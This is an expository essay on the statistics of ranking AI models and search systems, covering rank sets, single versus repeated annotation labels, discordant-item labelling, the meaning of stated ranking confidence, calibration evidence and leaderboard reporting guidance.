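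Later work has removed some of these restrictions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) allows earlier results to influence which comparisons people judge next, and replaces the ellipsoid with simultaneous intervals for the differences between models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the construction of Mogstad and colleagues to rankings that change with the type of prompt.

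### Expected rank correlation

Rank sets treat each model separately. Search researchers often want one number for the whole table, and Urbano and Marrero's work supplies one: the expected τ between the measured ranking and the true one. With m models, it is

E[τ] = 1 − 4 ÷ (m(m − 1)) × Σ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the test puts models i and j in the wrong order, and the sum covers all pairs. Averages add up whether or not the errors are independent, so the formula needs no assumption about how errors on different pairs are related. The probability of a fully correct order does need one.

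In the master's thesis *Toward Rank Correlation as a Measure of Confidence* (Delft University of Technology), Bavdaz (2018) tested how well this expected τ can be estimated from a single test. Checking an estimate requires the true ranking, so Bavdaz simulated scores with known averages. The simulations imitated the 76 systems in TREC's 2010 web search test and the 58 in its 2011 test, with 20 to 100 topics.

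Bavdaz estimated the pair probabilities in three ways, two that assume normally distributed scores and one that resamples topics. With 50 topics, the usual number, all three estimated τ with an average error of about 0.02 to 0.03. With 100 topics, the error fell to about 0.01. For a variant of τ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the error at 50 topics was 0.03 to 0.04.

The older split-half method did much worse. It ranks the systems on two sets of topics and uses the τ between the two rankings to estimate the τ between one ranking and the true one. This estimate is too low, because two noisy rankings usually agree less with each other than with the true ranking. For example, a true τ of 0.9 might appear as 0.81.

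Resampling instead consistently underestimated the number of swapped pairs, especially with few topics, as Hall and Miller's result would lead us to expect when many systems are close.

Bavdaz also put a confidence interval around τ. This is harder because it depends on how often two pairs of systems are swapped in the same test. 76 systems give about 8 million combinations of pairs, so Bavdaz calculated only a random sample of them. These intervals were usually too wide, so they contained the true τ more often than their stated confidence level. The split-half intervals contained it far less often than they should have.

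### Four descriptions of one ranking

The same ranking can look almost perfect or rather doubtful, depending on which of these measures is used. One example is a ranking of ten evenly spaced models whose scores have independent errors of equal size, where each neighbouring pair has a 5% chance of being in the wrong order.

| Measure | Value in the example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the whole order is right | 62% | Whether every place in the table can be taken literally |
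| Probability that the best model comes first | 95% | How reliably the test picks the winner |
| Expected τ with the true ranking | 0.98 | How many pairs are likely to be swapped |
| 95% rank sets for all ten models | About four ranks for a model in the middle, two or three for the best | Which ranks each model can still hold |

An expected τ of 0.98 means that about 1% of the 45 pairs, or 0.45 pairs on average, are in the wrong order. A single swapped pair makes the whole ranking wrong, and at least one pair is swapped in 38% of tests. Nearly all the swaps are between neighbours in the ranking, so a reader who cares only about large differences can ignore them.

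The first three values come from the true gaps between the models, which are known here but not in a real test. Estimating these values by resampling brings back the overconfidence about close models, and the entries of a rank probability matrix have the same weakness. Rank sets have less of this problem because they leave a pair unordered unless the data clearly separate the two models. But they are the least informative of the four about how likely each order is, since a set of four ranks doesn't show which rank is most probable.

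Someone choosing a single model can use just the list of models whose rank sets include first place. In the example, that list usually contains two or three models, although the best model comes first on the test 95% of the time.

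## Is it better to buy more labels per item or more items?

Builders of test sets often pay several annotators to label each item, then record the majority answer. The same money could buy one label each for more items. If a builder can afford 3,000 labels, is the better of two models more likely to rank first with one label on each of 3,000 items or three labels on each of 1,000?

In the running example, only model A is right on 6% of items, only model B is right on 4%, and 10% of labels are wrong at random. A majority vote of three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time.

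With one label on each of 3,000 items, A's expected lead is 48 items with a standard deviation of 17.3, so B comes first about 0.3% of the time. With three labels on each of 1,000 items, the expected lead is 18.9 with a standard deviation of 10, and B comes first about 2.9% of the time. Even with perfect labels on 1,000 items, B would come first 2.2% of the time, because the sample of items can favour B by chance, and reducing that error requires more items rather than more labels per item.

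### The single-label theorem

Dorner and Hardt prove that, for any two models compared on binary labels, one label on each of mn items picks the better model more often than a majority vote of m labels on each of n items. The result requires a large enough budget and two assumptions.

Tripling the number of items multiplies the expected lead, measured in standard deviations, by √3, or about 1.73. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item multiplies it by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of one label. This factor is 1.18 in the example and can never exceed 1.5. Dorner and Hardt show that larger votes also fall short, since a vote of m labels always multiplies the lead by less than √m.

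This argument compares approximations or upper bounds, so Dorner and Hardt's proof uses the exact rates given by Cramér's theorem. It compares the rate for m items with one label each to that for one item labeled by a majority vote of m. If the labels are coin tosses, so are the majority votes, and both rates are zero. Above 50% label accuracy, single labels have the higher rate, and their advantage grows with accuracy. In the example, the logarithm of the error probability on a large test falls about 2.1 times as fast with single labels as with majority votes of three.

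The first assumption is the one that rules out a reversal. It requires labels to be at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right.

The second concerns label accuracy that varies from item to item. Voting helps less when accuracy is uneven, and it does nothing on an item that splits annotators evenly. Dorner and Hardt assume that this unevenness does not weaken votes much more on the items that only the worse model gets right, because that would take points from the worse model and make voting look good. Apart from that case, unevenness is a further argument against voting. In the earlier variant where all the noise came from 20 ambiguous items out of 100 discordant ones, three votes on each of 1,000 items would leave the error probability at 5.4%, the same as with one label per item.

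The theorem holds for large enough budgets, but it doesn't specify how large. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels are better at any budget, and they checked this by computing exact probabilities for more than four billion settings. These covered model and label accuracies from 50% to 99%, votes of up to 11 labels, and tests of one to 1,001 items. Voting did better only where both designs were almost certain to be right and differed by about one part in a trillion, which was probably rounding error. Single labels also did better in two thirds of the settings that broke the first assumption, but that share of the grid doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

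A builder can make voting cheaper by collecting two labels per item and buying a third only if they disagree. In the example this takes 2.18 labels per item on average, so 3,000 labels cover 1,376 items. B then comes first about 1.3% of the time, down from 2.9% but still more than four times the single-label figure.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined the same question for machine translation, using graded scores instead of two-way labels. It simulated repeated studies by drawing from about 140,000 ratings by professional translators, and measured stability as how often a second study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the first. Studies that rated n documents once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

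Rater assignment also mattered. Having the same rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability for English to German, compared with assigning translations freely. A strict rater then lowers all the systems' scores together. This assignment costs nothing extra.

### When repeated labels are worth buying

The theorem assumes that unlabelled items are free. If items cost money, a builder who uses single labels has to buy more of them. The table gives the probability of ranking B first with 3,000 labels, and the item price, as a multiple of the price of a label, above which a vote of three labels per item is the better use of money.

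| Noise rate | One label on 3,000 items | Three labels on 1,000 items | Item cost above which three labels win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 8.3% | 12.8% | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 24% | 28% | 0.7 labels |

An online comment costs far less than four labels. A medical scan with a patient's consent may cost far more.

Search researchers face a similar choice between more topics and more judged documents per topic. *Hypothesis Testing with Incomplete Relevance Judgments* (Carterette and Smucker, 2007) treats each topic as a win for one of two systems. With few judgments, the winner is uncertain. If the apparent winner is the real one with probability λ, the test needs 1/(2λ − 1)² times as many topics. This is the same factor as for noisy labels, with λ in place of label accuracy.

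At a certainty of λ = 0.68, the test needs 192 topics in place of 25. Carterette and Smucker tried this on 2,000 random pairs of TREC systems. Reaching that certainty on 192 topics took 794 judgments on average, fewer than five per topic, while judging 25 topics to the usual depth took 4,161, or about 166 per topic. For pairs in which the better system wins 75% of topics, the sparse test found a significant difference 83% of the time, slightly above their 80% target. They judged different documents rather than the same document repeatedly, so this result supports breadth over depth in general but not the theorem itself.

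The advantage disappeared when adding a topic took as much effort as making 20 judgments. In that case, judging 25 topics until the order was certain took the least total effort in more than half the trials.

Real topics take about half that much effort. Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues, in *If I Had a Million Queries*, timed TREC assessors. By their figures, choosing a query and writing down what counts as relevant took a little over two minutes, about as long as ten judgments. They concluded that about 100 queries with 30 to 60 judgments each was the best design for ranking systems.

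Repeated labels also help if the builder needs accurate scores and not just the right order. Model A is right on 80% of items. With 10% label noise, it scores about 74% on single labels, however many items the test has, and about 78.3% on majority votes of three labels. Even for accurate scores, the best number of raters can be small. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to score explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to. For most of the budgets, the estimates were most accurate with one or two raters per input, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

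A third reason to repeat labels is that noise can favour the worse model. In the earlier example, labels were 75% accurate on items that only the better model gets right and 95% accurate on items that only the worse model gets right. With one label on each of 3,000 items, the worse model ranks first about 85% of the time. Using the same 3,000 labels for majority votes of three on 1,000 items lowers this to 43%, and votes of five on 600 items lower it to 28%. Voting narrows the difference in accuracy between the two groups, which adding more items with single labels doesn't do. It works only if most annotators would label each item correctly. If most of them misread sarcasm, for example, voting makes the wrong label more likely on sarcastic items.

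With more than two classes, the answer isn't settled. Dorner and Hardt suggest that the most common answer among many labels might carry enough extra information to make voting competitive with labeling more items. It doesn't if wrong labels are spread evenly across the classes. In a ten-class version of the example with 40% noise, B ranked first 0.8% of the time with single labels on 3,000 items and 5.3% of the time with the most common of three labels on 1,000 items. The result could differ if errors cluster on one plausible wrong class.

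If the question is only whether A beats B on a particular set of items, such as a fixed exam, there are no new items to buy, but more labels per item still help. On the 1,000 items where A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40, the chance of ranking the models in the wrong order falls from 0.5% with one label per item to roughly one in a million with a majority vote of three labels per item. Ambiguous items again limit the gain.

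Dorner and Hardt still advise collecting several labels on a small sample when designing a test, because disagreements can expose unclear instructions. Once the instructions are fixed, they recommend one label per item.

### When the target is a range of opinion

Several recent studies instead recommend ten or more raters per item, mostly because they measure something different. Dorner and Hardt take the majority's answer as correct, while these studies often measure how closely a model matches the whole spread of human answers.

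Suppose people rate each item on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings of each item average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Model A always predicts 0.50 and model B always predicts 0.55. If a test scores each model by its distance from the average rating, A's true advantage is 0.05. With one rater per item, the rating is usually off by more than that, and the measured advantage shrinks to about 0.005. With 100 raters per item, it is about 0.034. If a budget of 2,500 ratings covers 2,500 items once, the measured advantage is about 5.2 standard deviations above zero. If it covers 25 items with 100 raters each, the figure is about 7.3. The example overstates the case for the second design because B makes the same error on every item. If B's errors varied, 25 items would be a poor sample of them.

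In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran simulations fitted to real ratings of offensive and toxic posts. When they scored models by average distance from the mean human rating, using up to 100 raters per item gave stronger evidence than spreading the same budget over more items. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer, more items were better. A model that is slightly closer on an item usually stays closer when the ratings shift a little, so extra raters rarely change which model is counted as closer.

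*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2026) extended the work to categories. For every dataset, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten labels per item. Based on these results, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends buying more items to measure agreement with the majority vote, and more raters to measure the range of opinion.

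The rule of buying one label per item does not always hold. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest budget that separated two simulated models by accuracy against the majority vote. The best design used one rater per item for toxic comments, but 40 for a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety and 100 for a set of posts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries.

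This doesn't refute the theorem either, because adding raters in the simulation makes the models steadier as well as the labels. Each simulated model gives as many answers per item as there are raters, and the test scores its most common answer. A classifier that gives one fixed answer per item wouldn't become steadier with more raters.

In the same study, the toxic comments came in batches of 20, each labelled by one group of people. When the simulation kept those groups together, the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Because each person's habits affect a whole batch, builders can get more from the same budget by spreading it over more annotators as well as more items.

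*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied a different task, predicting how a panel of raters would label an item after seeing only some of the labels. Spreading labels evenly over items again beat concentrating them on fewer items, in all 15 budget settings and significantly in 14. Each extra label on the same item helped, but less than the one before.

### Labelling only where the models disagree

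For two models and two-way labels, running both models first and labeling only the discordant items is much cheaper than any of these designs, and it works because only those items can change the order. In the example, about 300 of 3,000 items are discordant, so labeling those gives the same 0.3% error probability as labeling all 3,000.

Finding one discordant item now means running both models on ten unlabelled items, so the cost of items matters more when deciding whether to vote. At 10% noise, voting over three labels per discordant item is better than using one label when an unlabelled item, including the cost of running both models on it, costs more than about 0.4 times as much as a label.

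Labeling only the items on which two models disagree saves money only for that comparison. The labels are enough to estimate the gap in accuracy between the two models, but not either model's accuracy. A third model will disagree with the first two on other items, which then need labels too. With many models, all of them may agree on so few items that little is saved. If there are more than two classes, the builder also has to decide how to treat items on which both models are wrong in different ways.

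Rechecking suspicious labels in an existing test can bias the result, even if every correction is right, when the choice of items depends on which model the recorded label favoured. Suppose the recorded labels give A 58 of the 100 discordant items and B 42. With 10% noise, about four of A's 58 really belong to B, and about six of B's 42 really belong to A. If B's developers ask an expert to recheck only the 58 items that B lost, about four items move to B and A's lead falls from 16 to about 8. If A's developers recheck only the 42 items that A lost, the lead rises to about 28. Rechecking all 100 gives the true lead of about 20.

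The rechecking rule must therefore treat the models alike. An expert can recheck every item on which the models disagree, as long as the expert does not know which model gave which answer. Using a ResNet-50 to find suspect ImageNet labels was a problem because it flagged items where one particular model disagreed with the label.

When people score each model's output separately, as in machine translation, a builder can also spend more of the budget on some models than on others. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) test this in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. They score every model on a few items, then pick each next model to score with probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so weak models soon use less of the budget. In simulations of a large translation contest, this ranked the top models better than scoring every model equally often.

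The bias here comes from the order of the items. If annotators score the hardest items first, a model that is dropped early has a low average because it was scored only on hard items. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by treating each score as the model's quality plus the item's difficulty plus noise. They estimate quality and difficulty, predict the missing scores, and average every model over the same items. This removes the bias if hard items are equally hard for all models, but it cannot correct for an item that is hard for only one of them.

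Choosing labels to get the ranking right can also distort the scores. *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries* (Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways of choosing which search results to judge. One picks the documents most likely to separate two systems, and the other draws documents at random with known probabilities. Both ranked 24 systems in roughly the same order as a much more fully judged test. The best system on that test had a mean average precision of 0.324, compared with 0.306 under random sampling and only 0.098 under the method designed to separate systems. Random sampling preserves the scores because documents that were less likely to be drawn can be given more weight. A test builder can apply the same correction to labels bought mainly for discordant items.

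## What does "95% confident in this ranking" claim?

Some doubt about the ranking remains however a builder spends the labelling budget, and leaderboards often express that doubt as a single percentage. At least four calculations can produce this percentage, and they can give very different results on the same data.

Take the test of 1,000 comments on which only model A is right on 58 and only model B on 42. A leads by 16 comments, with a standard error of about 10, and annotators get 10% of labels wrong at random. An analyst could report any of these numbers:

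| Reported number | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the p-value | 89% | If the models were equally good, 89% of tests would show a smaller gap than this one |
| Share of bootstrap samples that keep the order | 94% | A stays ahead in 94% of the tests made by redrawing these 1,000 comments with replacement |
| Probability over the unknown true labels | 99.4% | A is truly ahead on these 1,000 comments with this probability, if the noise model is right and every true split was equally likely beforehand |
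| Coverage of the rank set "first or second" | 95% | The method behind the set produces sets that contain the true rank in at least 95% of tests |

Only the 99.4% is the probability that a ranking is correct, and it applies only to these 1,000 comments. Under the same assumptions, the probability for all comments of this kind is about 94.5%. The rank set is uninformative with only two models, because "first or second" includes every possible rank.

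### From a p-value to the chance that A is better

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the models are equally good, so the p-value can't be the probability that they are. If two models tie, with each correct on 50 comments that the other gets wrong, the p-value is 1 and one minus the p-value is 0%. But someone with no other information should give each ranking a 50% chance.

The bootstrap share is at least on the right scale, since it is about 50% when the two models score the same (with tied resamples split evenly) and close to 100% when the evidence is overwhelming. But it only describes how resampled tests vary around the observed lead of 16. To get the probability that A is better, the analyst also has to use what was known about the gap before the test. The table shows how much that prior knowledge changes the probability for the same 58-to-42 result, using the normal approximation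 and measuring gaps against the noisy labels.

| What was known before the test | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every gap is equally plausible | 94.5% |
| Gaps between such models are typically about 3 percentage points | 93.5% |
| Gaps between such models are typically about 1 point | 87% |
| Even odds that A and B are the same model under two names; otherwise, gaps are typically about 1 point | 50% |
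| B is an upgrade that should lead by about 2 points, give or take 1 | 39% |

In the fourth case, there is also a 43% chance that neither model is better.

The first row matches both the bootstrap share, with ties split evenly, and one minus half the p-value. Both are therefore good approximations to the probability that A is better if the test has many independent items, the labels are unbiased, no prior evidence favours either model, and gaps between such models are usually several times the standard error. Adjacent models on a crowded leaderboard rarely meet the last condition.

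### What stays fixed

The four numbers also differ in what they allow to change.

| Reported number | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the p-value | New items from the same source | New labels from the same kind of annotators |
| Bootstrap share | Redrawn from the 1,000 already collected | Each item keeps its recorded label |
| Probability over the true labels | Fixed | Recorded labels are fixed, and true labels vary as the noise model allows |
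| Rank set coverage | New items from the same source | New labels from the same kind of annotators |

The metric, the annotator pool and the instructions stay fixed in all four. Only the probability over the true labels needs an explicit noise model, and its accuracy depends on that model. This probability also treats the ranked models' recorded answers as fixed. If a model's answers vary from run to run, the other three include some of that variation, because it adds to the spread across items.

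The 95% coverage of a rank set is a minimum. In the running example, where labels put A 16 items ahead on average, only about two tests in 10,000 would produce a set that misses a model's true rank. The miss rate is closer to 5% when models are nearly tied. Coverage describes the method over many tests, so it doesn't give the probability that one published set is right.

### A perfectly stable ranking

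Because the bootstrap never changes the labels, a ranking can stay the same in every resample and still depend on who supplied them. In *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, Dorent, Kujawa and colleagues (2023) ranked 16 teams on how well they outlined two structures in 137 brain scans: a benign tumour that grows on the balance nerve, and the cochleas, the organs of hearing. They then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples. The median and both quartiles of τ between the resampled and original rankings were 1, so at least three quarters of the samples reproduced the order of all 16 teams exactly, and the same team won in every sample.

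All 1,000 samples used the same outlines. The treating neurosurgeon and a physicist had outlined the tumours, and radiology fellows had outlined the cochleas under a protocol that included the modiolus, a small dark area at the centre. Cochlea scores largely decided the order. The top seven teams' median Dice scores were similar on the tumour, from 83.3% to 88.4%, but varied more on the cochleas, from 75.2% to 85.7%. The team with the best tumour outlines came second because its cochlea outlines were weaker.

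Annotators who left out the modiolus, or drew the edge slightly tighter, would therefore have changed the labels that mattered most. The ranking might well have stayed the same, but the 1,000 samples are no evidence either way. In the medical contests that Maier-Hein and colleagues reanalysed, using a different annotator left some rankings unchanged and changed others substantially.

Dorent and colleagues also tried other scoring rules. Using only one of their two measures gave a median τ of 0.98, and the first seven places stayed the same under every way of combining scores that they tried. They concluded that the ranking "can be interpreted with confidence". Their evidence supports this for the choice of scans and the scoring rule, but not for other annotators, or for other hospitals, since every scan came from one hospital and one scanner. They planned to add scans from elsewhere.

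Biased labels can produce the same stability. If the earlier test with labels biased against the better model had 100,000 items, the worse model would lead by about 600 items, or six standard errors, and would rank first in practically every bootstrap sample.

### Does stated confidence come true?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. We can check rankings the same way, by collecting many pairs ranked with, say, 95% confidence and counting how many are in the right order. This requires a true order, so researchers use simulations or compare a less thorough measurement with a more thorough one.

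Carterette (2007), in *Robust Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, ran the second kind of check on TREC search systems. Confidence here is a probability over unknown labels, because nobody has judged most of the documents. Carterette wanted 75% confidence to mean at most a 25% chance that further judging would reverse the order.

Each trial began with ten systems chosen at random. Carterette revealed judgments for documents returned by two of them until confidence in the order of those two reached 95%, which typically took about 250 judgments, or five per topic. Carterette then used only these judgments to compute a confidence for every pair among the ten systems, and treated the order under NIST's full judgments as correct.

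Carterette compared two ways of assigning a probability of relevance to unjudged documents. The first, used in earlier work on minimal test collections, gave every document a 50% chance. The second estimated the chance from how the systems had ranked the document, giving more weight to systems whose highly ranked documents had so far been judged relevant.

| Stated confidence in the order | Orders that were right, 50% assumption | Orders that were right, estimated relevance |
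|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 61.7% | 61.9% |
| 60–70% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| 70–80% | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| 80–90% | 69.0% | 84.9% |
| 90–95% | 78.0% | 93.1% |
| 95–99% | 70.4% | 93.4% |
| 100% (rounded) | 68.3% | 98.9% |

Under the 50% assumption, the order was right about 70% of the time whether the stated confidence was 75% or 100%. This is a serious failure because more than a fifth of the pairs had a stated confidence of 95% or more. With estimated relevance, accuracy rose as stated confidence rose, and was only slightly below it at the highest levels.

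Carterette also imagined a bookmaker who sets odds from the stated confidence and takes one-dollar bets on the opposite order. If the confidence were perfectly calibrated, the bookmaker would break even. With the 50% assumption, the bookmaker lost an average of $5.34 per bet (with any single loss capped at $100), compared with $0.39 with estimated relevance.

Confidence can be well calibrated even when the ranking is poor. Even with estimated relevance, the ranking of the ten systems had a mean τ of only 0.555 with the fully judged ranking, so about 22% of pairs were in the wrong order. But nearly half of all pairs had a stated confidence below 70%, so a reader would have known to distrust the order of many of them.

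The better method became overconfident at around 97%, apparently when one system in a pair had far more judged documents than the other. Carterette suggested capping the stated confidence at 95% as a stopgap. The check also treats NIST's judgments as the truth, so it tests whether the method allows properly for missing labels but can't detect wrong labels or predict the order that other assessors would produce.

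Later checks have been narrower. In *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections*, Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2010) computed an interval for a new system's score over all the ways the missing judgments might turn out. They treat wide intervals that overlap other systems' intervals as a warning that the comparison needs more judgments.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) tests a noise model for language models that grade many answers in one batch, where one verdict can influence the next. The researchers fitted the model, then used it unchanged to predict how each judge would behave on 100 new batches. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 quantities, and both misses came from the same judge. This is reassuring about the noise model but doesn't test a ranking. With only 36 quantities, the result would also be unsurprising if the true coverage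 were 85%.

On crowded leaderboards, bootstrap shares probably overstate the chance that two models are in the right order. If true gaps between models are typically about the size of the standard error, pairs with a bootstrap share of at least 95% have an average share of about 98%, but only 94% of them are in the right order. Bavdaz's simulations of search systems showed the same overconfidence.

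### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Calibration requires a true order, and on some tasks there may be more than one. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to one group and 40% to another, and each group has a settled view of which comments are offensive. On the 100 comments that separate A from B, the larger group sides with A on 60 and B on 40, while the smaller group sides with A on 30 and B on 70.

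| Standard | Result on the 100 comments |
|---|---|
| Larger group's labels | A leads by 20 |
| Smaller group's labels | B leads by 40 |
| Majority vote of all annotators | A leads by 20 |
| Average agreement with a random annotator | B leads by 4 |

The majority vote always matches the larger group here, so the smaller group's strong preference for B has no effect. If a builder collects one label per comment from a random annotator, each model's expected score is its average agreement with the annotators, which puts B ahead. On a large enough test, the builder would be almost certain that B is better, even if the stated target was the majority's opinion.

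Defenders of the majority order can point out that many decisions are shared. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up for everyone, and a company that can deploy only one model needs a single ranking. Defining the correct label as the population's majority vote, as Dorner and Hardt do, also gives the true order the exact meaning that a confidence claim requires.

Ranking the models separately for each group can also make noise look like a difference of opinion. Suppose four groups have identical views, and each labels 250 of the 1,000 comments in the running example. Each group's ranking then has about a 21% chance of putting B first, so at least one of the four will put B first in about 61% of tests.

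Critics object that the majority-vote ranking depends on whom the builder recruited. If the smaller group made up 55% of the annotators instead of 40%, the majority vote would put B ahead by 40. High confidence in A's lead is therefore largely confidence that the builder recruited the right mix of annotators. Aroyo and Welty want labels to record disagreement, and on their view a test should report the distribution of opinion, or at least a ranking for each group. In the example, it could report that A suits 60% of annotators better and B suits the other 40% better.

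This can matter in practice. In Palotti and colleagues' study of health searches, the search systems ranked in a noticeably different order under laypeople's labels than under medical students', and the makers of a search engine for patients have good reason to care about the laypeople's order.

The majority order is a defensible target when one decision applies to everyone, as long as the builder names the population. When different people can use different models, there is little reason to merge their opinions into one ranking. In both cases, builders should first check that labels differ more between groups than they do when the same group labels the items again.

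### A statement for a leaderboard

A single percentage can't convey all this, but a short paragraph can. Here is one for the 58-to-42 result, with invented figures for the other models and the extra checks:

> Model A ranks first of ten models on accuracy, measured against one label per comment from US crowdworkers. Its 95% rank set, built for all ten models together, is 1 to 3. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead over second-placed B is −0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, for new comments from the same source with labels from the same pool of workers. A stayed ahead of B in 94% of bootstrap samples, but this is not the probability that A is better. Two crowdworkers independently labelled 200 of the comments and agreed on 82%, which implies a noise rate of about 10% if their errors are random. UK annotators relabelled the 100 comments on which A and B disagreed, without seeing the models'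 answers, and A's lead fell from 16 comments to 10. These figures don't cover other metrics or languages.

The lead in percentage points belongs next to the confidence figure because we can be highly confident in a ranking even when the gap is trivial. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that a minor difference in scores can give an algorithm a better rank without mattering in practice, and that an algorithm may win by chance if nobody checks how robust the ranking is.

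Current guidance on AI evaluation covers parts of this statement. NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), summarised in NIST's *New Report*, separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second, so a leaderboard has to specify which one it ranks by. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already treated questions as a sample from a larger population and given formulas for comparing two models on that basis.

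NIST also wants evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Its example, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. For the wider population of questions, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. The mixed model splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and an AI model's inconsistency on the same question. It has no separate term for errors in the answer key, although NIST notes that unusual difficulty estimates can help find problematic questions.

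A companion document, AI 800-2, is at an earlier stage. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the three sections of AI 800-2 covers analysing and reporting results.

The broadest recent advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to report uncertainty with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of tests, while a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the analyst's prior assumptions. If a leaderboard prints only "95% interval",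 readers have to guess which kind it is.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to check AI judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and to use the same graders for every model. Using the same graders is sensible but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Fiedler found that one grader can have different error rates on different models. Evaluators should also keep full logs of the models' answers and the judges' verdicts, which would make it easier to check the labels again later.

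The NAAIMES document excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it gives no advice on what a rank means. It calls for human checks on AI judges but not for a second set of human labels from different annotators. Such relabelling is the check in the model statement most likely to expose a bias that the original annotators share.
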